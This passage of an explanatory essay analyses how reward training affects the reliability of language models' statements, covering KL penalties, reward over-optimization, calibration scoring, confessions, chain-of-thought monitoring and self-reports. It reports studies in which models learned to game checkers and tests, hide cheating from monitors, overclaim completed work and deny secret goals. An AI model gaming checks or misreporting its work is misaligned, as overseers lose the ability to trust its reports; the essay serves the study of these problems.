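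However, the penalty preserves the reference model's bad habits as well as its good ones. Suppose the rater can see whether the program works, and gives 1 for a true report and 0 for a false one. Without a penalty, the best policy would never write "works" for a broken program. With $\beta = 1$, it still does so for 3.9% of broken programs, down from 10% in the reference model, and the likelihood ratio rises to about 25.

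The KL penalty preserves more false statements if the reference model's statements are rarely true. If that model reports failure for one broken program in 1,000, the same truthful reward raises that rate only to about 7 in 1,000, even at $\beta = 0.5$. The same would happen with a popular misconception that the reference model learned from human writing.

### When the judge stops being reliable

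The penalty is also meant to keep the policy among outputs that the judge can assess. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues studied this with summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Their reward models were quite sensitive to facts in ordinary summaries. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the smaller reward model preferred the original 92.9% of the time and the larger one 97.2%. Policies trained against these models with a KL penalty produced summaries that people rated as more accurate than those from models that had only imitated human summaries.

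Stiennon and colleagues then varied the penalty while training policies against an earlier reward model. People liked the summaries more after light optimization. As optimization increased, they liked them less, although the reward model predicted otherwise, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. This is called reward over-optimization. One over-optimized summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

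The content of these samples had drifted from the posts, in addition to the garbled spelling. Six of the eight published samples mention an attempted compromise, whether the post was about a broken fridge, old scars or a colleague who watched Netflix at work, but none of the human summaries of those posts mentions one. If the phrase appears regardless of what happened, a reader learns almost nothing about the post from it.

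This policy had moved about 250 nats from the reference model, hundreds of times as far as the reporter that always writes "works". A penalty strong enough to prevent such garbling could easily still allow the reporter's smaller change. Similarly, in the picture game, the KL term restored grammar without fully restoring people's understanding.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the pattern more precisely. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called it the gold standard. Smaller proxy models learned to predict its preferences, and policies then trained against the proxies. With $d = \sqrt{D_{KL}}$, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

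$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The score rises, peaks and then falls. The formula implies that it returns to its starting value at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the KL divergence at the peak. Larger proxies with more data gave higher gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model.

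Gao and colleagues also tried choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs instead of training the model. The KL divergence from the original model is then $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 0.64 nats for four outputs. This is larger than the divergence when our reporter stops admitting failure.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" set the KL penalty to zero in most of its experiments. When the penalty was varied, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It raised the proxy score at a given distance, but without a measurable gain in quality. The paper cautions that this result could depend on its training settings. It also notes that distance is a poor measure of how much has changed, since a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behavior.

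Improving the reward model may therefore help more than tuning the KL penalty. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adjusting the penalty coefficient $\beta$ raised the gold score, but correcting the reward model as the policy changed raised it further.

These experiments can detect when a proxy departs from the gold standard, but not when the gold standard itself is wrong. If the gold model scored the report "works" higher regardless of what the program did, the gold score would rise even as the reports became worthless.

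### Rare outputs with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that no KL penalty, however strong, can guarantee protection against errors in the reward if those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is what the developer wants and $X$ is the judge's error.

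Suppose the judge mistakenly gives a score of 1,000 to an output that the reference model writes once in a million times. A policy that writes it once in a hundred times gains about 10 in average reward and diverges from the reference model by only about 0.08 nats. If another output scores a million and has a probability of one in a trillion, writing it once in 100,000 times also gains about 10, with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. If the scores are heavy-tailed under the reference model, even rarer outputs can continue this pattern without limit, so a policy can reach any average reward with almost no divergence while being no more useful than the reference model. $Z(x)$ is then infinite for every $\beta$, so the formula for the best policy no longer applies.

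If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to $V$, and $V$ has no upper limit, the best policy becomes arbitrarily useful as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality, though.

They tested two open reward models on random text, and one of them also on text from a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models would score unusually highly. If 1% of outputs were the best text they found, the KL divergence would be about 13 nats, and the average reward would rise by only about 0.02. So this failure doesn't seem to be a serious problem for those models, and a bounded reward prevents it altogether.

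But a bounded reward wouldn't have helped our reader. The rater's scores already stay between 0 and 1, and "works" still loses its value as evidence. The rater has a modest preference that applies to every broken program, which is probably a more common flaw in a judge than an enormous score for a rare text.

### Pulling the model back at intervals

Developers can also hold a policy near its starting point by resetting it. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, keep a running average of the policy's parameters during training. At intervals, they replace the policy with this average and set the average back to the original model. This undoes some of the drift while keeping much of what the policy has learned.

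They tested this on Lee's relay from French through English to German, with larger networks. These are the final scores:

| Training | English (BLEU) | German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the second translator learns | 36.3 | 30.8 |
| Both learn, reward only | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| KL penalty added | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| Practice on human translations added | 35.2 | 32.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 36.3 | 32.9 |

Elastic Reset kept the English as close to human translations as it would have been if the first translator had never changed, and lost little of the improvement in German. But the comparison put the KL penalty at a disadvantage. Elastic Reset returned to the first translator's original version, while the KL penalty, to match earlier work, measured distance from a language model trained on English text. The penalty could therefore discourage bad English but not fluent mistranslations, much like the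 language-model term in Lee's experiment.

On a second task, GPT-2 learned to complete film reviews positively. Elastic Reset scored 0.611 for positive sentiment, compared with 0.596 for ordinary training with a KL penalty, and the model drifted slightly less. Both differences are within the margin of error. The method might slow our reporter's decline, since each reset would bring back some honest reports. But it adds no information about whether programs work, so training on the rater's preference would start removing those reports again.

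### Do current recipes keep the penalty?

Many RLVR recipes have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an influential recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, explains that RLHF aims to adjust a model without moving it far from its starting point, whereas a model learning to reason at length may have to move much further. This fits Sullivan and Koller's theorem that limiting drift limits reward. The team also rewarded correct answers directly, so there was no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. Its list of improvements doesn't include a separate test of removing the penalty, so we can't tell how much that helped.

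Later reports give similar reasons for removing the KL term. *MiMo* (2025) says that training was no less stable without it. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removing it common practice and reports no over-optimization. The reason was practical for *Aryabhata 2* (2026), whose reference model didn't fit in memory alongside the policy. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) notes that the standard settings of prime-rl, a public training library, include no KL term.

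*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) still uses a corrected version of the KL penalty and varies its strength by subject, with a weak penalty or none for mathematics. The DAPO team complained that developers of leading reasoning models kept key details of their training private, so those developers may handle the penalty differently.

Even a recipe that includes a penalty may not optimize the objective at the start of this section. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, explain that developers can't calculate the divergence over every possible text, so they estimate it from samples. With $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for a token, the two common estimates are

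$$k_1 = -\log\rho, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log\rho$$

Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ are right on average, but training depends on their gradients (the direction in which they push the parameters). The push from $k_1$ is correct on average if developers subtract it from the reward. If they put it in the loss, the other usual place, the push averages zero and the penalty adds only noise. GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem, puts $k_3$ in the loss. Training with this setup was stable but pushed toward a different objective, and the resulting models did worse than those trained with $k_1$ in the reward.

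Shah and colleagues also found that a weaker penalty gave better scores in mathematics. The penalty helped most clearly when out-of-date copies of the policy wrote some of the training attempts, a method large runs often use to save time. A penalty of 0.005 then kept training stable where it otherwise failed. But in *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a penalty of 0.001 didn't prevent collapse in a similar setting and lowered the best accuracy. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), where the reward was the model's own confidence, a penalty of 0.005 slowed the collapse only moderately.

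Some KL penalties limit how fast a model changes without tying it to its original language. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse, but that term measured the distance from the copy of the model that had just written the training attempts. Under such a penalty, a word's meaning could still drift a long way in small steps.

These studies mostly judge the penalty by accuracy and training stability, which are weak evidence of whether reports and reasoning keep their meaning. That matters because RLVR often leaves such text unscored, and the penalty would do the most to preserve the reference model's habits in unscored text. Those habits won't necessarily change without the penalty. *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for images and text that trained for 150 steps without one and stayed within a divergence of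 0.3. But a low figure is only mildly reassuring, because with our rater, a divergence of 0.28 nats per report would be enough to reduce the likelihood ratio of "works" from 9.5 to 1.3.

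## What else can tie words to the states they describe?

A KL penalty compares the policy with an earlier model, but it doesn't check whether the report matches the program it describes. Researchers have tried several other ways to tie words to the states they describe. One keeps the model's usage steady by a different method. Others reward statements that match the facts or what the model itself did, and still others try to improve the judge. Most of these methods need someone who can check at least some statements, and those that use a reward give the policy something new to exploit.

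### Repeated imitation

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) borrow an idea from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. They copy the current model, the student, to make a teacher. The teacher trains briefly with a partner for reward, then writes a set of messages. The student imitates those messages for a limited number of steps, and the cycle repeats with the improved student.

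Limiting how long the student imitates the teacher is meant to protect the language, because in a short time the student learns the teacher's regular habits, such as a better translation of a common word, but not its odd ones, such as a row of stray full stops. A test in a toy version of Lewis's game supports this explanation. When the student copied the teacher's exact probabilities instead of sample messages, long imitation passed on the drift too.

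Lu and colleagues also used the relay from French through English to German. In the last column, a separate model reads the English and tries to pick the matching photo out of 20:

| Training | English (BLEU) | German (BLEU) | Right photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 29.4 | 15.7 | 21.9% |
| Only the second translator learns | 29.4 | 22.0 | 21.9% |
| Both learn, reward only | 14.5 | 27.1 | 9.7% |
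| Practice on human translations added | 29.7 | 27.4 | 23.7% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning produced the best German and kept the English as good as before. But its lead over plain training on human translations is small, and people who compared sentences from the two methods had no clear preference. Its main advantage is that it needs no human text after the initial training. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle partway through, the English soon began to drift. Rare words also caused problems throughout, as when the first translator wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad" for a sentence about a man climbing a rock wall.

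The method adds no reward for a policy to exploit, but it also doesn't check the messages against what they describe. Suppose a coding agent's teacher has learned from a careless rater to write "works" every time. That habit is regular and easy to imitate, so the student would probably learn it too. Each new student also continues from the last one, so nothing returns the reports to what they were at the start.

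### Scoring stated confidence

Developers can tie words to facts more directly by asking for a probability and scoring it against the outcome. Suppose an agent writes that its program works with confidence $q$. Let $a$ be 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, charges the agent $(q-a)^2$. If the program really works with probability $p$, given everything the agent has to go on, the expected reward is

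$$-p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = -(q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

The agent's choice of $q$ affects only the first term, which is highest when $q = p$. If the program has an 80% chance of working, the average penalty is 0.16 for stating 80%, 0.20 for stating 100% and 0.25 for stating 50%.

The score also rewards reports that tell programs apart. An agent that states 80% for every program is perfectly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right, but its reports don't indicate which programs work. Its average penalty is 0.16 per report. If the fallible reporter stated 97% where it now writes "works" and 18% where it writes "fails", its average penalty would be only 0.05.

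Used alone, this reward has an obvious loophole when the model also chooses the answer it is rating. It can give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and pay nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding 1 point for a correct answer. A model that states its confidence honestly then expects

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The choice of score matters. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would average −0.19, while a deliberate error at 0% confidence would score 0. Deliberate errors would pay better whenever the best available answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

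Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and often removed one or both of the paragraphs it needed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. The "ranking" column gives the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.50 is no better than a coin flip:

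| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Calibration error, new tasks | Ranking, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Brier term added | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Rewarding the model only for correct answers left its stated confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. On new tasks, it also made calibration somewhat worse than before training. The Brier term fixed much of this with almost no loss of accuracy. Prompting the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty helped far less, leaving a calibration error of 0.34.

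The drop from 0.37 to 0.03 overstates the improvement. A model with 62.1% accuracy that stated 62.1% every time would have an average Brier score of about 0.24, where lower is better. The trained model scored 0.21 and the ordinary one 0.37, so a model could get most of the gain just by learning its overall success rate. The trained model's ranking score of 0.69 shows that it also learned something about individual answers, but not much.

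All of this depends on the outcomes being labeled correctly. If a judge decides what counts as correct, the same calculation rewards the model for stating the probability that the judge will approve. For example, if developers score an agent's confidence against a weak set of tests, the best policy's "90%" will mean a 90% chance of passing those tests, although a user will read it as a 90% chance that the program works.

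### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models don't ask for a probability. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

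They propose announcing a confidence threshold $t$ with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering is worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An agent that is 80% sure its program works would score −1 on average by writing "works", so it does better by writing that it doesn't know. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula).

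The threshold holds only if the grader catches errors. Suppose the intended threshold is 75%, but the grader catches half of the wrong answers and gives the others full credit. Answering then raises a model's expected score whenever its confidence is above 50%. If the grader catches only a quarter of the wrong answers, any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score, just as it does under ordinary grading. Developers could compensate with larger penalties, but only if they knew how many errors the grader was missing.

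Kalai and colleagues also explain why staying close to a pretrained model wouldn't solve the problem. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a pretrained model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

### A report that is scored only for honesty

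The rater in our earlier example preferred "works" to "fails", so the same reward that reinforced good code also reinforced false reports. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honest reporting separately. After the model has answered, the developers ask it for a second report, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model can admit to cheating without losing the reward it got by cheating.

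In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it said it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. The chance that it would break an instruction and not confess averaged 4.4%. That figure seems to be a share of all runs, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If so, the share of violations that went unconfessed was higher. For example, if the model had misbehaved in a fifth of the runs, it would have failed to confess in about 22% of those runs.

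In a second experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to write answers that fooled this judge, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. Its confessions, however, became more accurate, and by the end they disclosed nearly every violation. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will convince the judge.

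That explanation seems plausible for the letter, where anyone can count the words. It is less convincing for an agent that skipped one file out of two hundred, since it is very easy to claim "I read every file." If the judge can't tell a true confession from a false one, the honesty reward no longer favors the true one. The reward still removes the pressure to overclaim, as long as the judge doesn't simply prefer confessions that admit no faults.

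A model could also exploit the reward by confessing to a violation after every task. It would never miss one, but its confessions would carry no information, so the rate of false confessions matters too. OpenAI says that missed and false confessions mostly come from honest confusion, but it describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept. The method also leaves the original answer unchanged, so a user benefits only if someone asks for the confession and passes it on.

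### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Confessions come after the work. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, instead reward a chain of thought for being informative about what the model does next. For a prompt $x$, the model makes $n$ attempts, each with its own reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$. The reward for attempt $i$, before an adjustment for length, is

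$$\log \frac{\pi(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\big(\pi(o_i \mid x, z_1) + \dots + \pi(o_i \mid x, z_n)\big)/n}$$

Averaged over many attempts, this reward estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output for a given prompt. Suppose one of four attempts ends in a program that just prints the expected test results. If that program has a probability of 0.8 given the reasoning from its own attempt and 0.1 given the reasoning from each of the other three, the reward is $\log(0.8/0.275)$, or about 1.07 nats. If the program is equally probable in all four cases, the reward is zero, because its own reasoning didn't help predict it.

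Anwar and colleagues trained small models on three tasks with a built-in way to cheat. In one, a checker for difficult math problems accepted any negative number. A model rewarded only for passing the checker learned to write genuine-looking mathematics and then submit a negative answer. As in the training environments that Chen's team built, nobody had penalized the model for revealing its plan. (The researchers had hinted at the loophole in the prompt, which made cheating more likely.)

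A monitor is another model that reads the reasoning and looks for cheating. Adding a reward for fooling the monitor made the problem worse. When the mutual-information reward was added as well, the model never started cheating on the math task and stopped cheating on a coding task. On a third task, translating theorems into a formal language, it cheated less but didn't stop.

This reward needs no labels, so developers can use it where nobody can check the state. But its formula doesn't include the state, so it ties the model's reasoning to what the model does next, whether or not the model is right about the world. If an agent wrongly reasons that a program works and then writes "works", its reasoning still predicts the output perfectly.

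Even as a guide to behavior, information about the output may not be the information a reader needs. Let $Y$ be some property of the output $O$, such as whether a program cheats. Then

$$I(Z;O \mid X) = I(Z;Y \mid X) + I(Z;O \mid X,Y)$$

Training could raise the second term alone. For instance, the reasoning might reveal the program's variable names but nothing about cheating. Training could also raise the first term through a private code, as the speaker did with "Mike has a hat".

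In their follow-up, Bakker and Anwar make private codes more expensive. They limit how far the model can change the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning, compared with the model before this training. The earlier model acts rather like a fixed listener, because text that used to lead to one program can't easily come to mean another. They tried this on a coding model that had already learned to cheat and hide it. The table shows how often a monitor that reads only the reasoning raised an alarm:

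| Training | Programs that cheat | Alarm if cheating | Alarm if not cheating | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.5 |
| Mutual-information reward alone | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 2.7 |
| With the limit on changes | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 9.6 |

Before this training, an alarm was weak evidence that a program did not cheat, but with the limit it became strong evidence of cheating. The absence of an alarm was still only weak evidence that a program did not cheat, since the monitor missed more than 60% of the programs that did. The limit also helped the model write good code. With it, 48.6% of the model's programs passed every test, compared with 20.7% without it. Much of the improvement came from the model cheating less, rather than from describing its cheating more openly.

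The simplest way for a model to exploit the mutual-information reward would be to copy the answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested this with the larger GPT-OSS-120B by telling it in the prompt what the reward favored. The share of its reasoning texts that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1% when the prompt said that predictable answers score well, and to 26.0% when it explained the formula and how to exploit it. They emphasize that openly strategic reasoning stayed at around 1% and that the measured information rose only a little. I find the copying more worrying than they do, because a description of the reward was enough to change what the model wrote. However, the reasoning remained easy to read and nearly as complete.

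### Training the judge as well

Wen's models became more persuasive while the people judging them had no chance to adapt. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the judge along with the model. Using models from the GPT-4 family, they had a large prover write solutions to school math problems and a much smaller verifier estimate whether each solution was correct.

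The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong solutions in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, in both roles. The new verifier learns to spot the errors that fooled its predecessors, so the sneaky prover has to find subtler ones.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover solely to get the right answer. It became the most accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. This is useful evidence about RLVR because it comes from human readers, whereas Sullivan and Koller relied on other models.

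The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge from round to round. By the end, they were as easy to judge as solutions from before reward training, and much more accurate. But the helpful prover remained less accurate than the prover trained only for right answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The benefit to people is encouraging because the prover had been trained to convince only a small model. Sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, although the researchers warn that this part of the human study may have been flawed.

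The verifier is an obvious target for exploitation, and the sneaky prover is trained to find its weaknesses. Over successive rounds, new attackers needed more training to fool it. Verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size withstood every attack after the first round, within the limits of the test, while smaller ones could still be fooled for several more rounds. When the verifier was as large as the prover, later rounds didn't make it more robust, and the solutions were hard to read. A stronger attack than those tested might still succeed.

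*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes dividing the work between two models to avoid the loss of accuracy. A fixed model solves the problem, and a second model is trained to rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check. The solutions appeared easier to follow, with no loss of accuracy, but the paper leaves a proper test with human readers to future work. A rewritten solution may be good evidence that an answer is right without describing how the first model found it.

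In prover-verifier training, researchers have to know which solutions are wrong before they can reward the sneaky prover or correct the verifier. For coding agents, developers could get some of that knowledge by planting bugs. They would then know that a program was broken even when the judge reading the report couldn't easily tell. A judge trained on planted bugs might still miss the kinds that agents produce on their own.

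## How much should a reader believe what a trained model says?

A developer can plant bugs and retrain the judge, but most readers see only the finished text. To decide how much to believe a claim, they need to know how often the model would write it if it were false. Training can raise that rate from 10% to 70% while the claim's wording stays the same, so readers can't detect the change from the text.

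### When the reader doesn't know the training

Before RLHF, the shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues studied was 7.4 times as likely to claim that a product had a feature when it did as when it didn't. After RLHF, this likelihood ratio was 1.4.

A customer who meets such an assistant on a shop's website can't tell which version is answering. Suppose they give a probability of $w$ to the version trained for approval. The chance of reading "it has the feature" in each state is then a weighted average of the two versions' rates. With products that have the feature on top and products that lack it below, the likelihood ratio is

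$$L(w) = \frac{0.875(1-w) + 0.978w}{0.118(1-w) + 0.679w}$$

| Chance of training for approval | Likelihood ratio of the claim | Customer's confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.4 | 88% |
| 10% | 5.1 | 84% |
| 25% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 50% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 100% | 1.4 | 59% |

If the two versions are equally likely, the ratio is 2.3, not 4.4, the average of 7.4 and 1.4. The version trained for approval makes 85% of the false claims that the customer might read, so the combined ratio is closer to that version's 1.4. Even a 10% chance that the model was trained for approval lowers the ratio by almost a third.

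But if the assistant doesn't claim the feature, the odds that the product lacks it rise by a factor of at least 7, whatever the value of $w$. So the customer can believe a disappointing answer without knowing anything about the training, as long as the assistant has the product details.

The customer can also test the assistant by asking about a product they already know lacks the feature. If the assistant says the product has it, $w$ rises from 50% to 85%. If it doesn't, $w$ falls to 27%, and the ratio for later claims rises from 2.3 to 3.4. After three such tests without a false claim, the ratio is 6.1. This works only if the assistant treats the test like any other question.

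### What decides the weight of a statement?

Developers seldom say how they rewarded each kind of statement, so readers have to estimate $w$. If training didn't reward the kind of statement in question, the model's original habits may survive, though training on other things can disturb them. If it did, the statement's reliability depends largely on whether the judge could check it. Even a judge with the facts may reward a statement for its effect rather than its content. Readers should also look for evidence that didn't come from the model, which doesn't make the statement more reliable but lets them rely on it less.

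| Statement | Did training reward it? | Could the judge check it? | Content or effect? | What else can a reader consult? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to a math problem | Usually, with RLVR | Yes | Content | The calculation |
| "I reviewed all the files" | Often, as part of a whole response | Seldom | Mostly effect | Logs of the agent's actions |
| "I am 90% sure" | Only in some recipes | Yes, if it knows the right answer | Content, if scored against outcomes | The model's record on similar questions |
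| Chain of thought | Usually only through the answer | Often it never reads the text | Neither, unless a grader scores the text | Reruns with part of the input removed |

The math answer deserves the most trust, as long as the check was sound and the reader's problem resembles those in training. The report of finished work deserves much less. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, agents were at most 1.9 times as likely to claim they had read everything when they had as when they hadn't, because they made the claim in more than half of the incomplete runs. An agent's admission that it skipped files deserves more trust than that claim, because it goes against what the reward probably favored.

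A model's stated confidence could deserve a lot of trust or very little, depending on whether training scored it against outcomes. A reader can find out which by recording the stated confidence for fifty or so answers and checking later whether those answers were correct.

The tests with hints showed that when a chain of thought doesn't mention something, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't use it. The reasoning a model does write down can be much stronger evidence. For example, a plan to cheat deserves attention because rewarding the answer gives a model no reason to write one down.

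### Statements about the model itself

Models also write that they enjoy a task, value honesty or intend to follow an instruction. Values and intentions affect behavior, so researchers can compare claims about them with what the model does. GPT-4.1 denied having a secret goal while pursuing one, and anyone who had read its instructions could see the mismatch. Claims about experiences are harder to check, because researchers have not agreed on what behavior would show whether a model enjoys anything.

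Self-reports are the usual evidence about people's pain or desires. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) asked how a model's self-reports could become evidence too. They gave little weight to the reports of existing models, which may have learned to write "I am in pain" from human text or from raters who liked such answers.

One proposal is to train a model on many questions about itself that have known answers, such as how accurate it is on a given topic, whether it wrote a given passage, and which part of the prompt most influenced its answer. Developers would hold back some kinds of question and test the model on those. If it did well, it might have learned to consult its own internal states, and the skill might extend to questions that nobody else can answer. The developers would also discard any feedback on claims about consciousness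 or feelings, so that training neither rewarded nor punished those claims.

The model might still be answering from what it had read about AI. Perez and Long would train a control model on similar questions that don't require self-knowledge, such as "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" instead of "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" They would compare how often the two models claim to have, say, desires. If the original model does so in 30% of its answers and the control in 10%, the ratio is 3, which they would count as introspective evidence for desires.

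This ratio shows how far training in self-knowledge changed the answer. To judge how strongly the answer supports the existence of desires, a reader needs a different ratio, the likelihood ratio. That depends partly on how often a model without desires would give the same answer after the same training, and nobody has a model that is known to lack desires.

They would also discount self-reports that change with trivial rewording of the question, or between models that differ only in the order of their training examples. Such inconsistency makes the report less credible, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks the state in question, just as a parrot that says both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain" may well feel pain.

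*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a method close to this proposal. The researchers train many copies of a model, each with a known behavior, such as answering math questions correctly only when given a password. They then train one small set of extra weights that makes any copy describe its own behavior, and test it on copies they had held back. They can check these reports against the behavior they trained into each copy, but they can't check reports of experience this way, because there is no way to plant a known experience.

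### What if developers train the answers directly?

Perez and Long saw that a company could reward its model for repeating the company's own opinion of AI consciousness, and that a romantic chatbot could win approval by professing feelings. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced a phrase from such answers, "as an AI language model", to fine-tuning data. The phrase doesn't occur in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of text used for pretraining. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a newer collection, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues used to fine-tune OLMo 2, a small open model.

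When asked "Are you conscious?", the finished OLMo model answered no in 23 of 25 attempts. When asked to answer in one word with no hedging, it answered no 15 times and yes 9 times. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes 19 times. A reader who sees only one of these answers learns mainly how the question was worded.

Šekrst concludes that trained denials of inner states are no better as evidence than trained affirmations. That seems right, and people often overlook it when they quote a chatbot's denial as reassurance. Šekrst acknowledges that the study doesn't rule out inner states influencing the answers. None of the models had more than 1.4 billion parameters, and a larger model might answer more consistently. But a developer can train a model to give the same answer however the question is worded, so consistency alone wouldn't show that the answer depends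 on the state it describes.

### Planting a thought and asking about it

Researchers can create an internal state themselves, so that they know the correct answer when they ask the model about it. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity on a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activity for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represents dust. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one, while adding the dust pattern to its activity.

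A response counted as a success only if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then named the right concept. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one. The true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%, so a successful report favors an injection by at least 6 or 7 to 1. A denial is weak evidence against an injection, since it lowers a reader's estimate of the probability only from 50% to 44% if we count every other response as a "no". In one trial with "ocean" injected, the model wrote "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

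Reports of injected thoughts depend on the model's internal state, but nobody has shown that OLMo's answers about consciousness do. Even for injected thoughts, the dependence applies only to detecting the thought and naming the concept. Opus also described how injected thoughts felt, and Lindsey warns that such details may be invented.

Three later studies used open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compared models at different stages of training. For *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation and removed it before asking. The last two columns show how strongly a "yes" favors an injection and how strongly a "no" favors its absence:

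| Model | "Yes" with an injection | "Yes" without one | Ratio for "yes" | Ratio for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, best layer | 53.9% | 0 of 30 trials | high | 2.2 |
| Gemma3-27B, pretraining only | about 40% | 42.3% | about 1 | about 1 |
| Gemma3-27B, finished model | 10.8% | 0% | high | 1.1 |
| Same, with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
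| Same, after reading about introspection | 39.9% | 0.8% | 50 | 1.7 |

Before any later training, Gemma reported injected thoughts about as often when there were none as when there were some. In OLMo, a model whose training stages are public, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers brought false reports close to zero, but training to imitate example answers didn't. Preference training therefore made this kind of self-report more informative, although the preferences weren't about injected thoughts.

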